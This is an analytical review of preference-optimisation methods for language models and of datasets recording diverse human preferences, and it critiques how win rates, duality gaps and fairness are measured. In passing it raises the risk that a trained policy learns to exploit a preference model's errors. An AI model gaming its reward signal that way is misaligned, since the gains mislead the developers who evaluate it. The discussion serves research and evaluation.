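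*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to compete against several of its own earlier versions at once. Wu and colleagues started from Gemma-2-9B-it, trained for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. The multiplayer policy had a length-controlled win rate of 57.27 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 56.09 for INPO, the best of the earlier methods tested, and 55.97 for SPPO. Its lead over INPO was larger on Arena-Hard, at 52.26 per cent to 48.03.

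Wu and colleagues trained the multiplayer policy on preferences derived from ArmoRM, a reward model that combines its ratings of an answer into a single score. Preferences derived from such scores cannot contain a cycle, so the policy's better results cannot come from handling cycles in its training signal, although Wu and colleagues attribute them to the approach's handling of non-transitive preferences. Steadier updates from using several past policies may explain the results instead.

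A second version trains several policies together, each with a different reward model. The three policies scored between 56.01 and 59.64 per cent on AlpacaEval, and all three scored below the single-signal version on Arena-Hard. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence guarantee does not cover the multi-policy version. They also write that their method competes favourably with the latest closed models on Arena-Hard, although the three closed models they tested scored between 77.58 and 98.11.

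Pásztor and colleagues trained the leader and follower of a Stackelberg game, in which the follower tries to improve on the leader's answer. In their larger experiment, they started from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and compared it with a version that other researchers had trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method based on the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Policy | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Instruction-following accuracy (IFEval) |
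|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.26 | 8.83 | 67.46 |
| DPO | 40.15 | 33.37 | 75.23 |
| Stackelberg leader | 25.59 | 35.04 | 71.71 |
| Stackelberg follower | 34.47 | 44.57 | 61.92 |

Pásztor and colleagues write that their policies have substantially higher win rates than DPO, but both the leader and the follower have lower raw rates. When the rates are adjusted for length, the leader is ahead of DPO by only 1.7 points and the follower by 11.2. However, the follower requires generating two answers and is less reliable at following precise instructions. DPO also learned from different answers and judgements, so this is not a clean comparison of the two methods.

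### Why one opponent is not enough

Testing policies against one fixed opponent gives each policy a single win rate, so the results always form a ranking. Suppose three policies always answer A, B and C respectively, and the raters are the 40/35/25 population from earlier. Each policy loses head-to-head to one of the others, but their win rates against a fixed opponent don't show this.

| Fixed opponent | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Apparent ranking |
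|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 35% | 60% | C, A, B |
| B | 65% | 50% | 25% | A, B, C |
| C | 40% | 75% | 50% | B, C, A |

Every column of results is accurate, but which policy ranks first depends on the opponent. The AlpacaEval results for GPM have the same limitation. The GPM policy beats GPT-4 Turbo more often than the Bradley-Terry policy does, but this does not establish which of the two trained policies would win if a judge compared them directly.

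Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that LLM judges in the AlpacaEval framework have non-transitive preferences, and that the ranking of models depends on which one serves as the baseline. They propose comparing every model with every other in a round-robin tournament, then fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the results. They checked the rankings against those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The tournament method raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent. It also raised the Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models are in the same order, from 82.1 to 86.3 per cent.

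A round robin among 20 models requires 190 pairings, whereas using one of them as the baseline for the rest requires 19. To avoid running every pairing, Xu and colleagues also developed Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which uses the results so far to choose the next pairings, as a Swiss-system chess tournament does.

Both kinds of tournament make the result less dependent on a single baseline, but they do not remove a bias that affects every match, such as a preference for long answers. The final Bradley-Terry fit also puts all the models in one order, even if the match results form a cycle, and that order depends on which models entered. In the 40/35/25 example, a round robin among A, B and C ranks B first. If a second copy of B enters, A comes first, with an average win rate of 57 per cent against B's 53, because A beats both copies. Researchers have to look at the table of match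 results to find cycles.

Pásztor and colleagues provide such a table for a smaller experiment. They trained each policy for 1,000 steps, starting from the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B. One policy used RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that stands in for ordinary RLHF, and another used the Nash-MD algorithm of Munos and colleagues. Each cell gives the row policy's win rate against the column policy.

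| | Starting model | RLOO | Nash-MD | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3% | | | |
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | | |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

The win rates contain no cycle. The follower beats every other policy, the leader and the Nash-MD policy are almost tied, and both beat RLOO, which beats the starting model. One score per policy would predict the margins fairly well. Multiplying the odds along the chain from the starting model through RLOO and Nash-MD to the follower gives the follower a predicted win rate of 76.7 per cent against the starting model, close to the actual 80.0.

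These win rates come from the same learned preference model that supplied the training signal, so they measure how well each method optimized that signal. Some of the gains might disappear with human raters, particularly if a policy had learned to exploit the preference model's mistakes.

Even a complete tournament can miss cycles, because each win rate is an average over many prompts. If three policies formed a cycle on every prompt, but it ran in one direction on half the prompts and in the other direction on the rest, every match would be a 50–50 tie. Policies can also form a cycle when no single prompt produces one. This would happen if everyone ranked the policies' answers A, B, C on 40 per cent of prompts, B, C, A on 35 per cent and C, A, B on 25 per cent. A cycle between policies is therefore not evidence of cyclic preferences among answers, and researchers have to examine the results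 prompt by prompt.

### The final policy and the average policy

In theory, these methods produce a policy that no opponent can beat by much. Zhang and colleagues and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* both prove that the duality gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. The gap is measured in average scores for GPO and in win rates for DSPPO. Wu and colleagues state a similar guarantee for multiplayer training. All three guarantees, like the one for SPPO, apply to the average of the policies from every round. Using that average means keeping all the models and picking one at random for each prompt.

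The experiments score the model from a single round instead. Pásztor and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for their final policy and leave this to future work. They note that EGPO, another method for solving the preference game, has such a guarantee.

An average policy's raw win rate against a fixed opponent is the average of its members' win rates. For the smaller GPM with SPPO, the three rounds average 39.6 per cent, compared with 45.6 per cent for the last round. A developer who chooses by AlpacaEval score will therefore keep the last model and give up the average policy's guarantee.

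In the 40/35/25 population, a rising win rate can hide a growing weakness in the policy. The next table uses the earlier example of the exact SPPO update with a step size of 10. The fixed opponent always answers B.

| Policy | A / B / C | Win rate against B | Strongest opponent's win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 / 33 / 33 | 46.7% | 53.3% (B) | 0.067 |
| Round 1 | 37 / 44 / 19 | 50.8% | 54.7% (A) | 0.093 |
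| Round 2 | 54 / 37 / 8 | 56.0% | 54.7% (A) | 0.094 |
| Round 3 | 77 / 18 / 5 | 60.3% | 53.2% (C) | 0.064 |
| Round 4 | 88 / 6 / 6 | 61.5% | 57.3% (C) | 0.146 |
| Average of rounds 1–4 | 64 / 26 / 10 | 57.2% | 53.0% (A) | 0.059 |

The policy's win rate against B rises in every round. But by round 4 it gives A so often that an opponent that always gives C beats it 57 per cent of the time, and its duality gap has more than doubled since the start. The average policy wins less often against B but is harder to beat.

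Three rounds are also far too few for the theorems to say anything about a language model. In the proof for DSPPO, the main terms limit an opponent's advantage over a 50 per cent win rate to

$$\frac{\eta}{4} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}{\eta T},$$

where $\pi$ is the opponent, $\pi_0$ the starting policy and $\eta$ the step size. The best choice of $\eta$ makes this $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/T}$. Consider an opponent who always gives one particular answer, to which the starting policy assigns a probability of $e^{-100}$. That is not unusually small for a text of a few hundred tokens. The divergence is then 100, and after three rounds the bound is about 5.8. Since no advantage can exceed 0.5, the bound is uninformative until roughly 400 rounds have passed. The theorem also assumes that each update is exact, which training a neural network on a few sampled answers does not achieve.

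A policy may become hard to beat long before the worst case given by the bound, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Estimating the duality gap by training an opponent

The duality gap depends on the strongest opponent's win rate. Researchers cannot search through every possible opponent of a language model, but they can train an opponent.

1. Freeze the policy they want to test.
2. Train a second policy to beat it, with the preference model's comparisons as the reward. Repeat from several starting models and with several settings.
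3. Choose the best opponent on one set of prompts, then measure its win rate $w$ on a new set.
4. Report $2w - 1$ as a lower estimate of the gap.

With 1,000 new prompts, the standard error is up to 1.6 percentage points for the win rate and 0.03 for the gap. The third step uses separate prompts because whichever of several opponents does best on one set of prompts does so partly by luck.

Researchers could also test a policy against an opponent that needs no training and so takes less compute. For each prompt, they could sample 50 answers from the starting model, compare each with several of the tested policy's answers, and keep the one that wins most often. They would need to score the chosen answer again with fresh comparisons, because picking the highest of 50 noisy estimates exaggerates the answer's strength.

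A high win rate for the opponent proves that the policy can be beaten under the preferences used in the test, but a low one is much weaker evidence that it can't, because training may have missed a stronger opponent. The win rate may also overstate how often people would prefer the opponent's responses if the opponent wins by exploiting errors in the preference model. Human raters, or at least a judge not used in training, should therefore make the final comparisons.

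Pásztor and colleagues' tournament contains one such estimate, although they do not present it that way. Their follower improved the leader's answers without seeing the Nash-MD policy's answers, so the leader and follower together count as an ordinary opponent. The pair beat the Nash-MD policy 59.4 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of at least about 0.19 on the preference model's scores.

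The Nash-MD policy was trained with a small penalty for diverging from its reference model, and this penalty may explain part of that gap. At the training weight of 0.001, a divergence of 50 would take 5 percentage points off an opponent's score. But the policy is clearly some way from unbeatable, although it beats the starting model 72 per cent of the time.

The follower's 60.5 per cent win rate against the leader cannot be used in the same way, because the follower has seen the answer it is trying to beat. In the 40/35/25 population, an opponent with that advantage would win 65.5 per cent of the time even against the Nash policy, whose gap is zero.

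The trained follower seems to have gained very little from seeing the answer it was meant to improve on. When Pásztor and colleagues showed it the Nash-MD policy's answers, it beat them 60.0 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent when it had not seen them. If it were winning by finding the right counter to each answer, as it would if the preferences formed a cycle, this difference should be larger. More likely, it had learned to write answers that the preference model scores highly against almost anything.

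Zhang and colleagues, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* and Wu and colleagues all define the duality gap or prove bounds on it, then evaluate their policies with benchmark scores. A small experiment with known preferences would be a good place to start measuring it. Pásztor and colleagues give a formula for the Nash policy when three groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If the groups' shares are $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$, each below one half, then

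$$\pi^*(A) = 1 - 2\alpha_3, \qquad \pi^*(B) = 1 - 2\alpha_1, \qquad \pi^*(C) = 1 - 2\alpha_2.$$

For the 40/35/25 population, this gives 50, 20 and 30 per cent. Researchers could train a language model to choose among three fixed answers to each prompt, with simulated raters drawn from such a population, and use the probabilities it assigns to the answers to calculate its exact gap. They could then train opponents against the same model. If those opponents found only a small part of the known gap, a low estimate for a policy that writes its own answers would be weak evidence that its gap is small.

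## Whether gains reach people with different preferences

A win rate averages over people as well as prompts, so it can rise while some people get worse answers. If 80 per cent of people like brief answers and 20 per cent like detailed ones, a model trained to be briefer can win most comparisons with the starting model even though the 20 per cent like its answers less.

| Group | Share of people | Starting model against itself | Trained model against starting model |
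|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer brief answers | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Prefer detailed answers | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 58% |

The average win rate rises by 8 points while the minority's falls by 20. With groups of these sizes, the average rises whenever the majority gains more than a quarter of what the minority loses.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, found a similar pattern among real people. They collected ratings of 21 language models, drew groups of 100 US raters at random, and took the model each group rated highest. They then averaged that model's ratings across the whole US sample and within subgroups such as non-white people. Models picked by all-white groups appeared to suit the whole population better than models picked by representative groups, but they suited non-white people worse. Perhaps white raters disagreed less among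 themselves and so picked the overall favourite more reliably.

### Recording who made each judgement

Researchers can only break results down in this way if they know which judgements came from the same person. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) note that 115 people made the comparisons in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset described earlier, and a group of 28 made most of them, but the public data does not separate one person's judgements from another's. *MixDPO* (2026) uses HH-RLHF as a control with relatively uniform preferences because the dataset has no demographic labels, but the lack of labels does not show that the raters agreed.

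PRISM gives each of its 1,500 raters a pseudonymous ID linked to a survey of their background and views. Kirk and colleagues recruited the raters in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. They asked each rater to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the rater, and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

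Zhang, Milli and colleagues built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters chose the best of four answers, mostly to prompts they wrote themselves, but for 2,582 prompts at least ten people judged the same four answers.

Two datasets followed in July 2026. Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026), in *Rushes*, recorded 44,226 choices that 8,167 people made while playing six interactive stories written by AI. The choices come from real users, but they show what people find engaging in a story, which may differ from what they want from an assistant. Players made only five or six choices each on average, too few to learn much about any one person.

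In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in an international survey of values. They had language models turn each person's survey responses into prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The respondents never saw these answers.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 raters | 3,603 raters | 2,000 survey respondents |
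| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 | 20 |
| Size | 27,172 sets of answers | 233,319 sets of answers | About 500,000 synthetic pairs |
| What people did | Scored each answer | Chose the best of four | Answered a survey |
| Median sets per rater | 19 | 67 | None |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | None |

PRISM is best suited to studying how one person's judgements fit together, because its scores rank all the answers a rater judged. It has only one rater per prompt, so it cannot show how a population divides over a particular set of answers. Community Alignment can show this roughly, because the share of raters who choose each answer directly estimates $w_k$, the share of people who favour that answer. Kim and colleagues' proportional algorithm has to infer $w_k$ from pairwise comparisons. With ten raters, an estimated share of 25 per cent has a standard error of about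 14 percentage points.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that choosing the best of four responses leaves the order of the other three unknown. Researchers therefore cannot calculate the preference probability for every pair, which they need to find the Nash policy.

The shared prompts in Community Alignment also avoid many contentious subjects, because the researchers told the language model that wrote them to leave out politics, physical and mental health, and human rights. PRISM covers abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, but each rater wrote their own prompts. So neither dataset shows how a large group of people would divide over the same answers to a political question.

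Community Alignment could help test the idea of offering users several answers. In the opening turn, raters see three answers written to represent different values and one ordinary answer. If the three value-based answers met Cai and Zheng's guarantee, raters would choose the ordinary answer at most 25 per cent of the time.

Recruiting a balanced sample was difficult for both projects. All of PRISM's raters speak English, and Agarwal and colleagues note that more than 40 per cent came from the United States or Britain. Community Alignment covers five languages, but its instructions were in English, so every rater needed to know some English. Of its Indian raters, 69 per cent were men and about 82 per cent had completed post-secondary education. Raters over 55 had trouble with the software, and some needed help by video call. Zhang, Milli and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced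 by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

### How narrow the answers are

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, some raters would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. When every answer shown is secular, the raters' choices cannot reveal this difference.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how often this happens by surveying 15,000 people. The survey was separate from the Community Alignment dataset and nationally representative of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Most sets contained one answer at each end of a scale of values, one balanced answer and an ordinary one from Llama-3.3-70B. The two scales come from research on global values. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the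 other from emphasizing economic and physical security ("survival") to emphasizing personal autonomy ("self-expression").

The researchers scored each person from 0 to 1 on both scales by averaging the answers that person chose. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and an LLM judge scored the responses. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression side of both scales. Only 41 per cent of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models.

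This does not mean that the models satisfied 41 per cent of people. The main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it excluded some evidence that people like what models usually produce. Chance also widened the range of human scores. Each person saw about 14 prompts across the two scales, or seven per scale if these were evenly divided. If someone picked at random among the three scored answers, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Each model answered all the prompts, so its averages should vary less. But chance cannot explain why the models all leaned the same way.

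Raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values. Averaged over the models, a set of four sampled answers included a traditional answer 15 per cent of the time and a survival answer 30 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, these figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

They also tested whether this variety makes preferences easier to learn. For each PRISM prompt, an LLM judge chose the answer closest to one value, and the researchers trained a model on its choices. The same judge then compared the trained model with the original. The table shows the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B after supervised training followed by DPO.

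| Value the judge preferred | Four separate samples from one model | PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | Four answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Writing the answers together helped far more than sampling from 21 models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues claim that it improved every method they tried on every value. But when they gave Llama-3.1-8B examples in the prompt instead of training it, its win rate for survival values was lower with the answers written together (42.8 per cent) than with PRISM's original answers (49.4 per cent).

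The judge in this experiment favored the same value every time, but people's average scores clustered near the balanced middle. The results are good evidence that a dataset needs varied answers, but they don't show that anyone surveyed would prefer the trained models.

### What a majority label leaves out

Even when ten people judge the same answers, developers may keep only the majority's choice, so a vote of six to four is recorded the same way as a unanimous one. If 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, a Bradley-Terry model trained on their individual judgements gives A a lead of $\log(60/40) \approx 0.41$. If the model is trained only on the majority label, nothing in the data limits A's lead, because the data contain no preferences for B.

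A test that uses majority labels does not detect this mistake. A model that always predicts A would score 100 per cent while agreeing with only 60 per cent of individual judgements. The majority label may also be wrong, because a small panel often misses a narrow majority.

How much of a six-to-four split is worth keeping depends on why the raters disagreed. They may have asked different questions, but PRISM suggests that this is not the only reason. Kirk and colleagues found groups of nearly identical prompts from different people. In one group, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Raters' preferences still differed within these groups.

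PRISM's raters also gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that ended with a question, and lower scores to refusals and to answers in which a model said that, as an AI, it had no opinions. Together, these and similar features explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Some of the rest may come from people using the slider differently, since two people who like an answer equally may give it 70 and 50.

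Community Alignment provides more direct evidence, because raters explained 44 per cent of their choices in writing. An explanation can show whether someone objected to an answer's values, disliked its tone or misread it. Researchers could then preserve disagreements about values and tone while correcting obvious mistakes. But people don't always know why they chose something, so repeated judgements would still help separate settled preferences from noise.

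### Tests with simulated people

Kim and colleagues ran three tests in which they used their proportional algorithm to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. In the first, 1,000 simulated people each had a ranking of ten colours, and the model answered questions about its favourite colour. In each of the other two, GPT-4.1 wrote answers for two invented groups that made up 80 and 20 per cent of the population. The groups were primary-school pupils and PhD students in one test, and people who liked friendly or unfriendly answers in the other.

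The fairness ratio in the table is how often the worst-served group's favourite appears, divided by that group's share of the population. A ratio of 1 means exact proportionality.

| Test | Win rate against the starting model: proportional | DPO | Fairness ratio: proportional | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.143 | 0.132 |
| Friendliness | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.501 | 0.379 |

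The proportional model had a higher fairness ratio in all three tests, but the colour result was still far from proportional. The exact formula guaranteed about 0.34 on average in the 20-answer simulation described earlier, so much of the shortfall probably comes from training the language model. The gain for expertise was tiny. If the 20 per cent group was the worst served, its kind of answer appeared 2.9 per cent of the time with the proportional method and 2.6 per cent with DPO.

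The win rates for friendliness are also hard to interpret. A fifth of the simulated people always prefer an unfriendly answer to a friendly one. If a comparison between two answers of the same kind counted as half a win, no model could win more than 80 per cent of the time. But both models did, so Kim and colleagues presumably counted these comparisons differently.

*PERSONA* (2024) uses 1,586 synthetic personas instead of a few broad groups. Each persona has 100 comparisons for training and 100 for testing. Half of the test comparisons use prompts from the same pool as the training data, and the other half use prompts from a separate pool. The separate pool tests whether a model can apply what it has learned about a persona to new questions, but not whether it can adapt to a new persona.

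Simulated people are useful for checking an algorithm because researchers know what each one is supposed to want. But they may be easier to satisfy than real people, whose preferences can depend on the topic. If a language model writes friendly answers and later judges them for simulated people who want friendly answers, the test leaves out anyone who likes jokes about cooking but not about a bereavement.

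### Tests with real people

Kim and colleagues ran a film recommendation test with real preferences but no language model. They drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons from rankings of 20 films by 1,297 users of the website MovieLens. The proportional policy beat a randomly chosen film 59.9 per cent of the time and had a fairness ratio of 0.49. Standard RLHF won 77.8 per cent of the time and the Nash policy 77.1 per cent, but both had a ratio of zero because they never recommended some users' favourites.

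The average upper bound on a film's support was 0.189, so the 20 bounds add up to about 3.8. As explained earlier, this guarantees a ratio of at least 1/3.8, or about 0.26, and the actual ratio was nearly twice as high. Representing everyone's favourites lowered the average win rate by 18 points compared with RLHF. A group that lied about its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under the Nash policy. The gain was below 0.1 points under a version of the algorithm shifted slightly towards majority rule.

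These figures cover the same 1,297 people whose rankings supplied the comparisons, so they do not show how well the policy would represent other viewers. The policy also recommends films without any information about who is watching.

PRISM gives a rough idea of how much people could gain from being given different models. When shown with three others, the most popular model in the US sample would be a rater's first choice only 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if raters chose at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. But in some of the other 55 per cent of cases, raters may have liked the most popular model almost as much as their first choice, so that figure probably overstates the possible benefit.

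Agarwal and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama-3.1-8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. An LLM judge scored each model's answers to 900 dilemmas on nine cultural dimensions. The researchers compared the scores with each country's results in an older study of middle managers. Training on PLURAL reduced the average error by up to 27.7 per cent relative to strong baselines, which included telling the original model which country the user came from, giving it the country's scores on the nine dimensions, and training it on Community Alignment.

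The researchers also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. They judged the PLURAL-trained models' answers to be more representative of their countries. However, the researchers asked which answer was more typical of common values in the country, not which one the person preferred. An Indian who disagrees with most Indians about obedience in children could correctly pick an answer they would dislike. The researchers also chose the 36 prompts on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the PLURAL-trained models' advantage may be smaller in ordinary use.

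### Demographic labels as stand-ins for preferences

A person's country is a poor predictor of what they want. In the survey of 15,000 people, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found large differences within every country on both scales of values, but no significant variation between countries on the everyday prompts they tested.

This is compatible with the results of Agarwal and colleagues, who could tell which of five countries a person came from 89 per cent of the time using their survey responses, and 78 per cent of the time using synthetic preferences derived from those responses. Many small differences can together identify a person's country even if knowing the country doesn't help much in predicting any one choice. Suppose that, on each of 41 unrelated prompts, 60 per cent of people in one country and 40 per cent in another prefer the first of two answers. Someone who saw all 41 of a person's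 choices could guess their country correctly about 90 per cent of the time, but someone who knew only the country would guess any one choice correctly 60 per cent of the time.

If the two countries are the same size, giving everyone the same answer pleases half the people. Giving each country its majority's answer pleases 60 per cent, and giving each person the answer they prefer would please everyone. Tailoring answers by country therefore achieves only a fifth of the possible gain.

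Survey responses have a similar weakness. PRISM's raters said in advance how much they valued qualities such as creativity and factuality in a language model. These views correlated only weakly with the qualities they later gave as reasons for choosing an answer. General values, such as the importance of family or work, could be even more weakly related to which answers people prefer.

The same label can also mean different things in different countries. In Community Alignment, "ethnicity" refers to racial categories in the United States, immigration status in France and nationality in Italy, because official figures on ethnicity are scarce in France and Italy. A finding about ethnic minorities in one country may therefore have no equivalent in another.

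Demographic labels are still useful for checking who gains and who loses. In the PRISM experiment, the white groups' choices left non-white raters worse off on average, which could happen even if those raters did not share one set of preferences. A developer could use labels to look for harm without using them to decide what each person sees. Grouping people by how they judge answers would add to this check, since a minority that prefers detailed answers may be spread evenly across every age and country.

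### Testing who benefits

A convincing test of a personalised model needs new raters as well as new prompts. Researchers could train the model on choices from most of the people in Community Alignment, show it ten choices from each remaining person, and have it predict that person's other choices on prompts it has not seen. The median rater made 67 choices, which would leave 57 for testing. In PRISM, the median is 19, which would leave only nine. After this first step, the new raters would also have to compare answers the model writes for them with answers from other models.

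The results for each group should come with a measure of uncertainty that allows for repeated judgements by the same person. If $n$ comparisons come from people who each made $m$ of them, the standard error of a win rate $p$ is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. Suppose the minority in the opening example made 200 comparisons and the trained model won 30 per cent of them. If 200 people made one comparison each, the standard error would be 3.2 points. If 20 people made ten each and the correlation were 0.2, it would be 5.4 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 19 to 41 per cent.

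Small groups can also produce large differences by chance. In PRISM, Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among raters in Asia than overall, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among raters in Africa. But Kirk and colleagues found that with random samples of 100 people, almost any of the top ten models could come first.

The most important comparison for a personalised model is with an ordinary model trained on the same human judgements but given no information about the user. Suppose the personalised model beats the starting model 64 per cent of the time, and the ordinary model beats it 62 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement then comes from training on more human feedback, and personalisation may have added very little. Researchers could also give the personalised model a different person's history. If people liked those answers just as much, the model would not be responding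 to their individual preferences.
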